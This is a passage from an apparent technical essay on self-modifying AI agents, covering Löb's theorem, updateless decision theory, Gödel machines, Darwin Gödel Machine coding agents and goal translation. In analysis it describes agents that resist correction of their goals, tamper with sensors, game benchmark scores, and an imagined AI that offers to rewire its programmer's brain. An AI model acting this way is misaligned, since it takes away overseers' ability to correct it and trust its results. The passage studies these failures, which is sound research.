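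The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it might change itself by accident or damage its own circuits. It will be indifferent even when its model of the world includes self-modification, as long as it calculates the total utility it maximizes as if it will keep its present policy.

The realistic agent keeps its goal. Suppose a possible successor would act worse than the current policy, judged by the current utility function, after some observation that could come next. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so choosing this successor would lower expected utility, and an agent that always finds the best action won't choose it. Any successor it chooses therefore acts as well as the original would have, and the same argument applies to that successor's choice of its own successor. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code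 with the same behavior. The argument covers only situations that the agent actually reaches.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly tautological, since the agent maximizes the quantity they use to measure performance. They also note three limitations. A realistic agent will resist people who want to correct a badly written utility function. If its designers meant it to learn its goal gradually, it will have an incentive to stop learning. It may also tamper with the sensor readings that its utility function takes as input, even though it won't change the function itself.

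Self-reference comes up at one point in their model. Actions can't select from all possible policies, because Cantor's argument that a set always has more subsets than members implies that there would then be more policies than actions could select. Actions therefore select names of policies, and some policies have no name. This doesn't limit someone building an agent, because every program is already a string of symbols that can serve as its name.

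### Agents that make small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assumed an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, let each choice fall short of the best by up to ε in expected utility. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value that the agent stands to lose from then on can be as large as

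min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of L that begins t − 1 steps from now counts today as γ^(t−1)·L, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of ε today may accept a successor that will lose as much as ε/γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound reaches the maximum of 10 after 67 steps, while reaching the maximum with γ = 0.99 takes more than 900 steps.

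Inaccurate beliefs do less damage in this model. If the agent chooses perfectly but its beliefs about the environment are off by at most ε, the worst loss is about

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which is roughly 1.65 out of 10 for the same numbers, however long the agent runs. Such an agent keeps choosing what is best according to beliefs that are almost right, and it rejects changes that would make things worse according to those beliefs.

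These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that an actual agent may do much better. They also assume that nobody outside corrects the agent. Still, the results give a builder a reason to prefer a patient agent to an impatient one, and to put more effort into the part that compares successors than into correcting small errors in the model of the reservoir.

In both papers, the agent judges a successor by working out what the successor would do in each situation. Reflective oracles give agents a similar ability. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of such agents, objects to this approach in *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join a research project in 2025. He argues that it is easy to trust someone when you can anticipate their every action, but an agent can't anticipate every action of a successor that reasons better than it does.

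### Löb's theorem and probabilities

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to show how an agent could trust a later self without predicting its actions. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

A consistent theory F can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". But a system that satisfies the 2013 reflection principle and gives 0 = 1 probability zero is certain of the probabilistic version, "if 0 = 1 is at least 90 percent probable, then 0 = 1". It is certain of this because it is certain that the probability is below 0.9, so it doesn't have to accept 0 = 1. Löb's proof fails for probabilities at internal necessitation, the step from "A is provable" to "it is provable that A is provable". A probabilistic system can take the corresponding step only with a small margin of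 error, and Löb's argument allows no margin.

Removing the obstacle doesn't give an agent a reason to trust anything. Yudkowsky wrote in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the 2013 result, that the problem would remain until someone had a computable version of the theory and had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it. Logical inductors later supplied computable probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* is an attempt to describe the self-modifying agent.

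### Updateless agents

Demski and colleagues define trust in another agent as not preferring to modify it when given the chance. Whether one agent trusts another can therefore depend on which modifications are available.

Their agents are updateless. An updateless agent keeps its initial probabilities, called its prior, and picks the response that it would have been best to commit to before it observed anything. An updateful agent instead revises its probabilities after each observation and then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

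A standard puzzle illustrates the difference between updateful and updateless agents. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, so an updateful agent that could rewrite itself then would become an agent that pays. Without the rewrite, it refuses after seeing heads, because paying can then only lose it $10. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

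One version of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy π that maximizes E(u | my policy is π), where u is utility. Suppose utility depends only on what the agent ends up doing, not on whether it got there by rewriting itself. Then for every policy that involves a rewrite, some policy without one is equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof is short because the agent makes all its decisions at the beginning, so there is no later decision to trust. However, no real program could settle its response to every possible observation in advance.

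UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time. After observation o, it takes the action a that maximizes E(u | my response to o is a). This can go wrong when two choices have to match. Suppose the agent presses a button twice and can't remember the first press during the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing red the other time, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. Since it would get more by pressing green both times, such an agent has a good reason to rewrite itself.

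The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* excludes such cases. Suppose the pump program acts in the morning and again in the evening, and can rewrite its code in the morning to force a particular evening action. The theorem makes five assumptions.

- **Limited Self-Modification:** a rewrite changes the response to only one observation, and can't force a further rewrite.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** forcing an evening action is worth exactly as much as doing outwardly the same thing in the morning, given that the evening program would take that action anyway.
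- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** the morning program values "the evening program takes whichever action comes out best when I compare morning and evening actions together" at least as highly as it values any specific pair of actions.
- **Action Coordination:** the morning program is certain that the action the evening program finds best by itself is also part of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the morning program is certain that the evening program will follow UDT 1.0, though it may not know what this will lead it to do.

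The conclusion is that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, a rewrite that forces evening action c is worth E(u | a this morning and c this evening), where a is the outwardly identical morning action.
2. That is at most the value of the best pair of actions.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best morning action combined with "whatever comes out best in the joint comparison".
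4. By Action Coordination, the morning program can replace this phrase with "whatever the evening program finds best by itself".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the evening program will do that anyway, so the condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best morning action without a rewrite.

The argument relies on trust only in line 3, where Faith in Joint Argmax adds the assumption that leaving a choice to the agent's own rule is at least as good as making the choice now. The other lines describe the agent's situation or its knowledge of that rule.

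Demski and colleagues admit that this assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. The agent's estimate of the later action's value must be as high as if it could predict the action, though it needn't be able to. The theorem also uses expectations of expectations, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. For these, they suggest the 2013 framework, which no program can compute. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims that the assumption needn't hold exactly, as long as the shortfall averages out to zero while the agent learns. This claim needs independent checking.

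The theorem assumes that rewrites always work as intended. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), a follow-up paper, "Communication & Trust", drops this assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. A pump program that runs its valves and its processor from the same power supply would need to allow for the chance that operating a valve disrupts its computation.

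Updateless agents also depend heavily on their priors. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* notes that in some senses they don't learn. This is a serious problem if the prior comes from a logical inductor, because its early prices can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent to behave as if it had updated, unless it has a reason not to. Suppose the predictor's coin may be biased, and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should pay only if it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. If the predictor averages over every possible sequence of practice tosses, the agent should ignore the ones it saw. Getting this behavior for conclusions that an agent reaches just by thinking longer is an open problem.

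### A better-informed successor

An example with made-up numbers shows what an agent has to believe about a successor that knows more than it does. The pump program gives a storm tonight probability 0.4. Releasing water now wastes some of it, so that option scores 0.7 whether or not the storm comes. Holding the water scores 1 on a dry night but 0 in a storm, because the tank overflows. Holding therefore has an expected score of 0.6, so the program would release the water.

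A draft successor can read a weather radar, which the present program can't interpret. The draft assumes that the radar is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not a storm is coming. When the radar shows "clear", the draft gives a dry night probability 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, and holds the water. When it shows "storm", the draft releases. Let r be how often the present program expects the radar to be right. Leaving tonight's decision to the draft is then worth

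0.6r × 1 + (0.4r + 0.6(1 − r)) × 0.7 = 0.42 + 0.46r.

The first term covers dry nights when the radar shows "clear", and the second covers all nights when it shows "storm". Stormy nights when it shows "clear" add nothing.

| Radar accuracy the program expects | Value of leaving the choice to the draft | Chance of a dry night when the draft is 93 percent confident of one | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
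| 0.9 | 0.834 | 0.93 | Install the draft |
| 0.6 | 0.696 | 0.69 | Release the water itself |

The draft's code, confidence and goal are the same in both rows, and the program doesn't know in either row what the draft will do tonight. The answer changes at an accuracy of about 0.61. If the program expects the draft to be right about as often as its confidence implies, it should install the draft. By the self-trust theorem, a logical inductor can eventually expect this of its own later prices, but the theorem doesn't cover a draft with different code.

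The danger comes from the draft overestimating the radar's accuracy, not from the modest accuracy itself. If the draft used the correct figure of 60 percent, it would release every night and score 0.7, the same as the present program.

The example also shows that the builder has to choose whose beliefs to use when scoring the future. A draft certain that storms never happen would always hold the water and expect a perfect score of 1. If the program judged each draft by that draft's own expectations, it would favor the most optimistic one, much as a hedonistic agent favors the utility function that is easiest to satisfy.

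In *Understanding Trust*, the earlier and later selves score actions with the same prior, so they can't disagree about a radar. They can differ only because the later self has finished more of its calculations. *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, describes a newer plan that is closer to the radar case. It uses two logical inductors that update, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI, to study when one should trust the other.

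### Whether accuracy brings truth back

The program's calculation uses probabilities for pairs of events, such as the radar showing "clear" and the night being dry. It doesn't contain the word "accurate". One could argue that "accurate" is just another word for "true", since the draft's forecast "tonight will be dry" is accurate if and only if tonight is dry, which is an instance of the T-schema. But a fixed list of forecasts, like Tarski's thousand sentences, doesn't require a general concept of truth.

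The program can also estimate r from records. It can let the draft make forecasts for a year without controlling the valves, then look at the nights when the draft was 93 percent confident of dry weather. If about 93 percent of those nights were dry, and the draft does as well at its other levels of confidence, the draft is calibrated. This check uses only the draft's outputs and later readings, as the computational view requires. If the program expects the draft to stay calibrated and to share its goal, the program will estimate that the draft's choice each night is at least as good as any choice the program could fix in advance.

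Everitt and colleagues' model fits this view well. Its utility function depends only on the history of actions and observations, so beliefs can affect the score only through how well they predict observations.

However, a draft could be calibrated over the whole year but overconfident in the thunderstorm season, when the decision matters most. A year of forecasts is also weak evidence about a successor that understands the test. In another MATS profile, Demski argues that observations of intelligent agents are harder to generalize from because such agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. No later reading can settle some of the claims a successor might act on, such as "tank_3 will never overflow". If the draft also replaces the gauge, its forecasts may match the new readings but not the actual water level. This is a problem about what the draft's goals refer to.

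An agent can use calibration instead of truth to judge its successor when the successor's forecasts can be checked soon and nobody has altered the instruments. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether the successor's beliefs match the actual state of the reservoir without being able to check them against a log.

The researchers also rely on a notion of correct belief in their analyses of these agents. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the agent's own expectations, so a realistic agent with a badly wrong picture of the reservoir could make a disastrous change without contradicting their theorem. Tětek and colleagues' bound for inaccurate beliefs depends on how far the agent's beliefs are from the right ones, which the agent can't measure. Here the idea of being right about the world is part of the researchers' analysis rather than the program, and McDermott wanted to keep semantics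 in that kind of analysis.

### Keeping the top level fixed

A builder might avoid much of this by never letting the agent rewrite the part that judges successors, as a commenter suggested in reply to *Seeking Collaborators*. The learning algorithm would be a "fixed meta level", but the AI it produced could still become very powerful. The commenter thought this might make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the AI will have desirable properties. In the pump program, the builder would freeze the utility function, the prior and the code that compares drafts, and allow rewrites only to the scheduler. Milawa's kernel is frozen in much the same way.

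Demski answered that the Löbian approach no longer interested him, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and rely on solutions that are less suspicious. He preferred proving safety properties of the whole system, including that those properties tile, to proving that every action is safe. That answers the worry that Löb's theorem makes the research needlessly hard, but it doesn't show that a fixed level wouldn't work.

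Another reply argued that if nobody knows what algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains inner agents with their own views about self-improvement. It added that knowing what the system converges to would not be enough, because interesting learning systems take too long to converge. The commenter responded that good enough guarantees would imply that such inner parts are too limited and contained to improve themselves, but doubted that people could work out how to train such a system within two decades.

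Everitt and colleagues also think that it would be hard to stop a highly intelligent agent from finding ways to modify itself, and that making it not want to is more robust. Freezing the judge is a good choice for a pump scheduler that can only output a list of valve settings. But if the scheduler can also run commands on the machine that stores the frozen code, or persuade an operator to edit it, the builder again needs to know whether the scheduler would want to change that code.

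## From the Gödel machine to coding agents that test their own rewrites

If a builder freezes the code that compares drafts, that code can't improve. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program with no frozen code. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. More than twenty years later, other researchers kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proofs with coding tests.

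### How the Gödel machine decides

One part of the Gödel machine interacts with the world, as the pump program's scheduler does, while the other searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its rewards, its starting code, whatever the builder knows about the environment, and a utility function, which is usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

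The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, and each of these can also propose a rewrite. The machine carries out the rewrite only if a proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(state at time t, with the switch on) > u(state at time t, with the switch off).

Here u is the expected utility from time t onward. If the switch is on, the rewrite takes over; otherwise the present program keeps running and searching. The time t is set slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. If t arrives before the check finishes, the machine leaves the switch off.

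One instruction lets a proof include observations. It first checks that reading part of the machine's memory won't change it, then reads it and adds a theorem such as "bits 6 to 9 are 1001 at time 7,775,555". Schmidhuber calls this an "interface between syntax and semantics". The machine accepts the theorem because its memory contains those bits, which is the closest the design comes to an account of truth. A gauge reading also reaches the machine as bits, but only the axioms about the environment connect those bits to the water.

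Schmidhuber's optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for its searcher to find a different one. The utility of leaving the switch off already takes into account every later rewrite the searcher might find. If a much better one were due tomorrow, waiting would have higher utility, so the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber concludes that the searcher couldn't prove it.

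That last step needs more than consistency, because a consistent theory can prove false things. Suppose an axiom lists tank_3 at twice its real capacity and the other axioms don't contradict it. The machine might then prove that it should switch to a schedule that floods the tank. If a later reading contradicted the axiom, the theory would become inconsistent and the machine could prove any target theorem. Schmidhuber notes that predictions with a probability below 1 don't necessarily cause such contradictions. But a builder who wants the theorem's guarantee still has to assume that the axioms are true of the machine and the reservoir.

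### Whether it meets the Löbian obstacle

People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents later rewrites from being destructive. He answered that the target theorem covers the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that one rewrite is good also accounts for every later rewrite it leads to. That is correct whenever the machine has such a proof. He doesn't discuss Löb's theorem, which affects whether the machine can find these proofs.

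The problem appears in one of his own examples, where he suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the brief time the change takes.

1. The faster searcher finds the same proofs as the old one, but sooner.
2. So it makes the same later rewrites sooner. Suppose one of them installs a program q.
3. Installing q sooner is good only if q really is better than the program it replaces.
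4. All the machine knows about q in advance is that the axioms will have proved q's target theorem.
5. To get from line 4 to line 3, the machine needs "if the axioms prove q's target theorem, then that theorem is true".

Line 5 is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, the machine can prove it only if it can already prove the target theorem for q. So the Gödel machine does meet the Löbian obstacle when it tries to justify a successor on the grounds that the successor acts on proofs. It could avoid line 5 by limiting the length of the proofs, but then it would have to check them all, which is the work the successor was meant to speed up.

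Other rewrites don't depend on the schema. For example, the machine could give the time saved by the faster searcher to the scheduler and keep the search on its old timetable. If it can show that the later rewrites will then be the same with or without the change, they cancel out in the comparison. Schmidhuber also describes an environment in which repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. There the machine can prove that it should stop searching and press the lever, because no program could do better.

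The obstacle therefore makes the machine too cautious rather than reckless. Schmidhuber accepts that it must ignore improvements it can't prove, and adds that humans can't do much in such cases either. The faster searcher seems to be a counterexample to the claim about humans. A builder who believes the axioms are true can see that finding their consequences sooner is useful, much as Davis could accept Milawa's rule for switching checkers. The machine can't prove that its axioms are true. It may change them, but Schmidhuber's example is adding theorems that already follow from the old ones, which wouldn't help.

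### Attempts to build one

The time the search takes is a more immediate difficulty. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones a larger share. If a program w needs f steps to produce its proof, the search takes roughly f/P(w) steps, where P(w) is w's share. With ten instructions to choose from and a program 30 instructions long, P(w) is 10^−30, so the search takes about 10^30 times as long as running w alone. Later rewrites might reduce this factor, but it applies in full to the search for the first one.

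*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a feasible implementation "remained elusive" until powerful language-model agents arrived. But those agents don't implement Schmidhuber's design, because they don't have to prove that their rewrites are useful.

Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, keep the name but define a self-improver by its results. An agent's loss in an environment is how far its score falls short of the best score that any agent in a given family gets there. A Gödel agent is one whose largest loss is as small as possible. Suppose three pump programs get these scores in two seasons:

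| Program | Dry season | Storm season | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 8 |

B is the Gödel agent, though A has the best average. The definition doesn't mention proofs, truth or what any symbol means, so it suits the computational view well. In this framework the environment keeps running while the agent thinks, so reaching the same decision faster can also count as an improvement. But the definition gives no way to find such an agent except trying every agent in every environment.

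Schmidhuber had used trials himself in the 1990s. His "success-story algorithm" let a program modify itself and occasionally undid changes that had not led to a lasting increase in its rate of reward. He considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method could only measure how useful a change was after the program had made it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) returned to measurement. Their agents write software. Each consists of a fixed language model and a surrounding program that supplies tools and instructions. The agent can edit only the program.

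They dropped proofs because they consider it impossible in practice, without restrictive assumptions, to prove that a change to such a system will help. For example, an extra tool for running tests may help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another. This reason is separate from Löb's theorem. Nobody has axioms that describe how a language model will respond to a new tool, so nobody can start such a proof.

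The system starts with an archive containing a single agent, which has one tool for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats these steps 80 times.

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its code, which creates a child.
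4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and children that do well enough go on to larger sets.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The tasks came from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, which has problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 percent for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes included a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and chooses the best.

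Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores here are for the smaller set of tasks they used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
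| Newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row isolates the self-referential part of the method by having the starting agent do all the rewriting. More than half of the gain on each benchmark remains, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on better agents writing better successors. The rest may depend on it, but this is hard to tell without more repeated runs. A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full method on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

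The last two rows show the value of keeping agents that score lower than their parents. The best SWE-bench agent had two such ancestors, and a rule that accepted only measured improvements would have rejected both. In theory, the Gödel machine can also accept a temporary loss, but only with a proof that it will lead to a larger gain later.

Some of the measured gain comes from choosing the best agent on the same tasks that produced its score. The best Polyglot agent got 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. Gains also carried over unevenly to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench raised the SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 percent. But with either of two other models, the agent developed on Polyglot raised the Polyglot score by only a little over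 one point, or about three tasks out of 225. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalize, but a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

Only 51.3 percent of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. This did no harm, because each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, and the system discarded the broken ones. A pump program could likewise test its drafts on a simulated reservoir. If it could test them only on the real reservoir, half its experiments might disable the scheduler.

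Zhang and colleagues also found that an agent can raise its score without doing the task that the score is meant to measure.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents better at coding tasks will also be better at rewriting themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper by Wang and colleagues from late 2025, reports that an agent's skill at coding tasks often doesn't match its skill at rewriting itself. The paper's method therefore measures an agent's potential by the combined test results of its descendants.

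Suppose agent A passed 6 of its 10 tests but its descendants passed only 10 of 40, while agent B passed 4 of 10 and its descendants passed 24 of 40. Counting each agent with its descendants, A has 16 passes and 34 failures, and B has 28 and 22. The method draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + passes), κ(1 + failures)),

where κ controls how widely the draws vary, and rewrites the agent with the highest draw. The average draw is about 0.33 for A and 0.56 for B. So B usually gets the next rewrite, even though A did better on its own tests.

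Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's true potential would be enough to simulate the Gödel machine. In practice they have to estimate it from the agent's existing descendants. The estimate gives some evidence about the next rewrite, but little about Fallenstein's millionth AI, whose design may have almost nothing in common with those tested so far.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence. The earlier systems showed it one failed attempt at a time. Here the agent can compare its attempts at several tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another line of descent. Both methods started from the same agent and ran the same number of tests.

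| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after development on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The five-point difference between the methods in the first row amounts to three tasks. The Polyglot result is more convincing because the agent also scored 93.3 percent on the full benchmark. In the last row, the agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced did slightly worse on the new benchmark than the initial agent. Liu and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee that an edit is correct, general or maintainable, and warn that a bad edit can persist in descendants.

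The Darwin Gödel Machine can't alter its archive or its way of choosing parents, but other projects let agents change more of the process. *Hyperagents* (2026) builds on the same archive but combines the part that does tasks and the part that writes new agents into one editable program. It also applies the method beyond coding. Live-SWE-Agent, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own tools while working on a task.

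### When the tests are wrong

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had screened its problems to make sure they were all solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (out of 500) that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

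This doesn't cancel the rise from 20 to 50 percent, because the earlier and later agents faced the same faulty tests. But errors in the tests do more damage in a self-improvement loop than in a single measurement. The loop favors agents that pass, so over many generations it can select agents that have adapted to those errors. If a pump simulator wrongly treated a brief overflow of the tank as harmless, the same process could favor schedulers that allow one.

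### Gödel, Tarski and Löb applied to growing models

In March 2026, *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) brought the theorems back into the discussion of systems that improve without proofs. Majumdar considers a series of ever larger systems, where U(n) is the probability that the nth system can solve a task drawn at random. He assumes that the mix of tasks never changes and that each system can do everything the previous one could, so U(n) never falls. Because U(n) is a probability, its gains can add up to at most 1, so they must shrink toward zero.

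The proof is correct but has few practical consequences. If every new version solved at least an additional one percent of all tasks, there could be at most 100 such versions. The theorem doesn't indicate when the slowdown begins, and it applies equally to a student who memorizes one more answer each day. Self-rewriting agents also break the second assumption. About half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's children did so when they lost the ability to edit code. An archive partly restores the assumption, since the set of tasks solvable by at least one archived agent never shrinks. A user with a new task would still have to know which agent to choose.

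The paper also has a logical part, which Majumdar says the proof of diminishing returns doesn't use. In this part, each system reasons in a consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, and it solves a sentence by proving or refuting it. By Rosser's version of Gödel's first theorem, every system has some sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Majumdar adds that a system can't define truth for its own language, by Tarski's theorem, and can't establish its own soundness in general, by Löb's.

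A language model that guesses answers doesn't meet these conditions. It may assert a sentence today and its negation tomorrow, so its assertions needn't form a consistent theory. It can also be right about a sentence that a given theory can neither prove nor disprove, since a coin toss is right half the time.

Majumdar leaves this possibility out of the paper's argument. He defines the sentences that a system settles by proof as a subset of all the tasks it solves. He infers that a sentence outside the subset is also outside the larger set, which doesn't follow, because the system might have solved it some other way. One could repair the argument by counting only proofs as solutions, but then it would no longer apply to systems that guess.

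Even for systems that reason by proof, the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Each system leaves some sentence unsettled, but the next one may settle it by adding an axiom. One sentence can stay unsettled forever only if a single program generates the whole series and the theories taken together are consistent. The unsettled sentences might also be too rare among the tasks to affect U(n).

One limit still applies to systems that guess and test. Any program that lists only true sentences of arithmetic will leave some out, no matter how many tests are added. But this has little bearing on whether a particular rewrite of a pump scheduler is an improvement, because a builder can judge that without settling every sentence of arithmetic.

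Löb's theorem has even less effect on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system accepts a child for passing tests, so it never has to conclude that something is true because a successor proved it. This method assumes that future tasks will resemble those in the tests.

### What the tests do not replace

These systems refute one version of the claim that self-modifying agents need a theory of truth, because they have rewritten themselves for many generations and become better at programming without any formal account of truth or reference. A builder who wants a better coding agent and can discard failed versions has no reason to wait for such a theory.

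The Löbian research aimed instead to justify trust in successors whose actions nobody can check in advance. Tests give much weaker assurance about such successors. If a draft scheduler passes all of 60 tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, a builder can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 5 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million decisions, the builder needs about three million tests without a failure. Both figures assume that the real situations come from the same source as the tests, which was the condition at issue in the 2013 dispute over statistical guarantees.

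Zhang and colleagues gave up proofs because nobody can write axioms for a language model, not because they found proofs unnecessary. If someone could write such axioms, an agent that used them to approve successors that also acted on proofs would face the Löbian obstacle again.

It is harder to say whether the tests themselves depend on a notion of truth. When auditors report that a test rejects correct programs, they seem to be comparing the test's verdict with a fact about the program. A defender of the computational view can reply that the auditors compared one procedure with another and trusted the more careful one. Current practice doesn't settle this, because people write the tests and notice when a test doesn't match what they wanted. Self-modifying agents have so far been able to leave that judgment to people.

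## What a successor's goals refer to

A goal that people have written and tested can still fail when a new version of the agent describes the world in different terms. Suppose the pump program's goal is to keep the water in tank_3 below 4 meters. Its successor predicts floods better by modeling the pressure at hundreds of points in the pipes, but it has no variable for the depth of the water in a tank. It can't apply the old goal until something converts pressures into a depth, and what it protects will depend on that conversion.

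### The written goal as evidence

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed that an AI should treat the goal its programmers wrote as a hypothesis about a target outside the program. Yudkowsky called this external reference semantics and meant it to fix a problem with goals that are correct by definition. Suppose a program that controls a pump has three such goals: preventing floods, saving water and keeping the pressure steady. If its programmers try to delete the third, the program will refuse, because its later versions would otherwise pursue only two of its three present goals.

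Yudkowsky compares three ways for an AI to represent what it is trying to achieve:

1. whatever the goal entry in its memory contains;
2. a particular description, such as "the water stays below 4 meters";
3. something outside the program, which the description approximates.

An agent with the first design can succeed by overwriting the entry, much as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent switched to an easier utility function. An agent with the second design won't overwrite the entry, but it will resist corrections. Yudkowsky recommends the third design, because the agent can then accept a correction as information about its target.

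He illustrates this with numbers that also fit the pump program. Suppose the program gives a probability of 90 percent to "the builder's real aims allow releasing water at night". If they do, the builder says so 80 percent of the time and almost never says the opposite. If they don't, the builder objects 90 percent of the time, stays silent 9 percent of the time, and approves by mistake 1 percent of the time. An approval raises the probability to 99.9 percent, and an objection lowers it to 0.1 percent. Even silence raises it to about 95 percent, because the builder is more likely to comment on something bad.

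Uncertainty about the goal also gives the program a reason to stay open to correction from its builder. If a plan has a 90 percent chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90 percent chance of being right, the plan has an 81 percent chance of achieving the target. Doubt about the description usually lowers every plan's score by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice. But a plan that disconnects the builder's keyboard scores lower still, because it makes the program less likely to find out where the description is wrong. This is true even if the program can't tell what the mistake might be.

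Yudkowsky warns that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. If the builder's messages just raise and lower a number beside each goal, and the program pursues the goals in proportion to these numbers, then the messages become its real goal, even if the numbers are called probabilities. In an imaginary dialogue he wrote, an AI concludes that its goal is to make its programmer satisfied with its goals, and then offers to rewire the programmer's brain. To avoid this, the program has to model the builder's wishes as a cause of the messages. It then gains nothing by forging a message, because that doesn't change the wishes.

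The AI also has to learn that its programmers are reliable, and at first it learns this from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky accepts this circularity as unavoidable. He adds that if the AI has an independent reason to distrust its programmers, their assurances can't remove that reason, because untrustworthy programmers would give the same assurances.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

External reference semantics gives an agent a reason to revise its goal, but no procedure for restating that goal in a new model. De Blanc (2011) proposed such a procedure in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology here is an agent's model of what exists. His example of a crisis is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that has no clearly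 defined atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal.

Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model. De Blanc looks for a function φ that converts each state of the new model into probabilities for the states of the old one. The new utility function, U∘φ, assigns each new state the average of U under those probabilities.

To choose φ, he pairs it with a function φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which needn't be an exact inverse. Each model should be able to stand in for the other. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the effect of a command there, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. In symbols, the method minimizes

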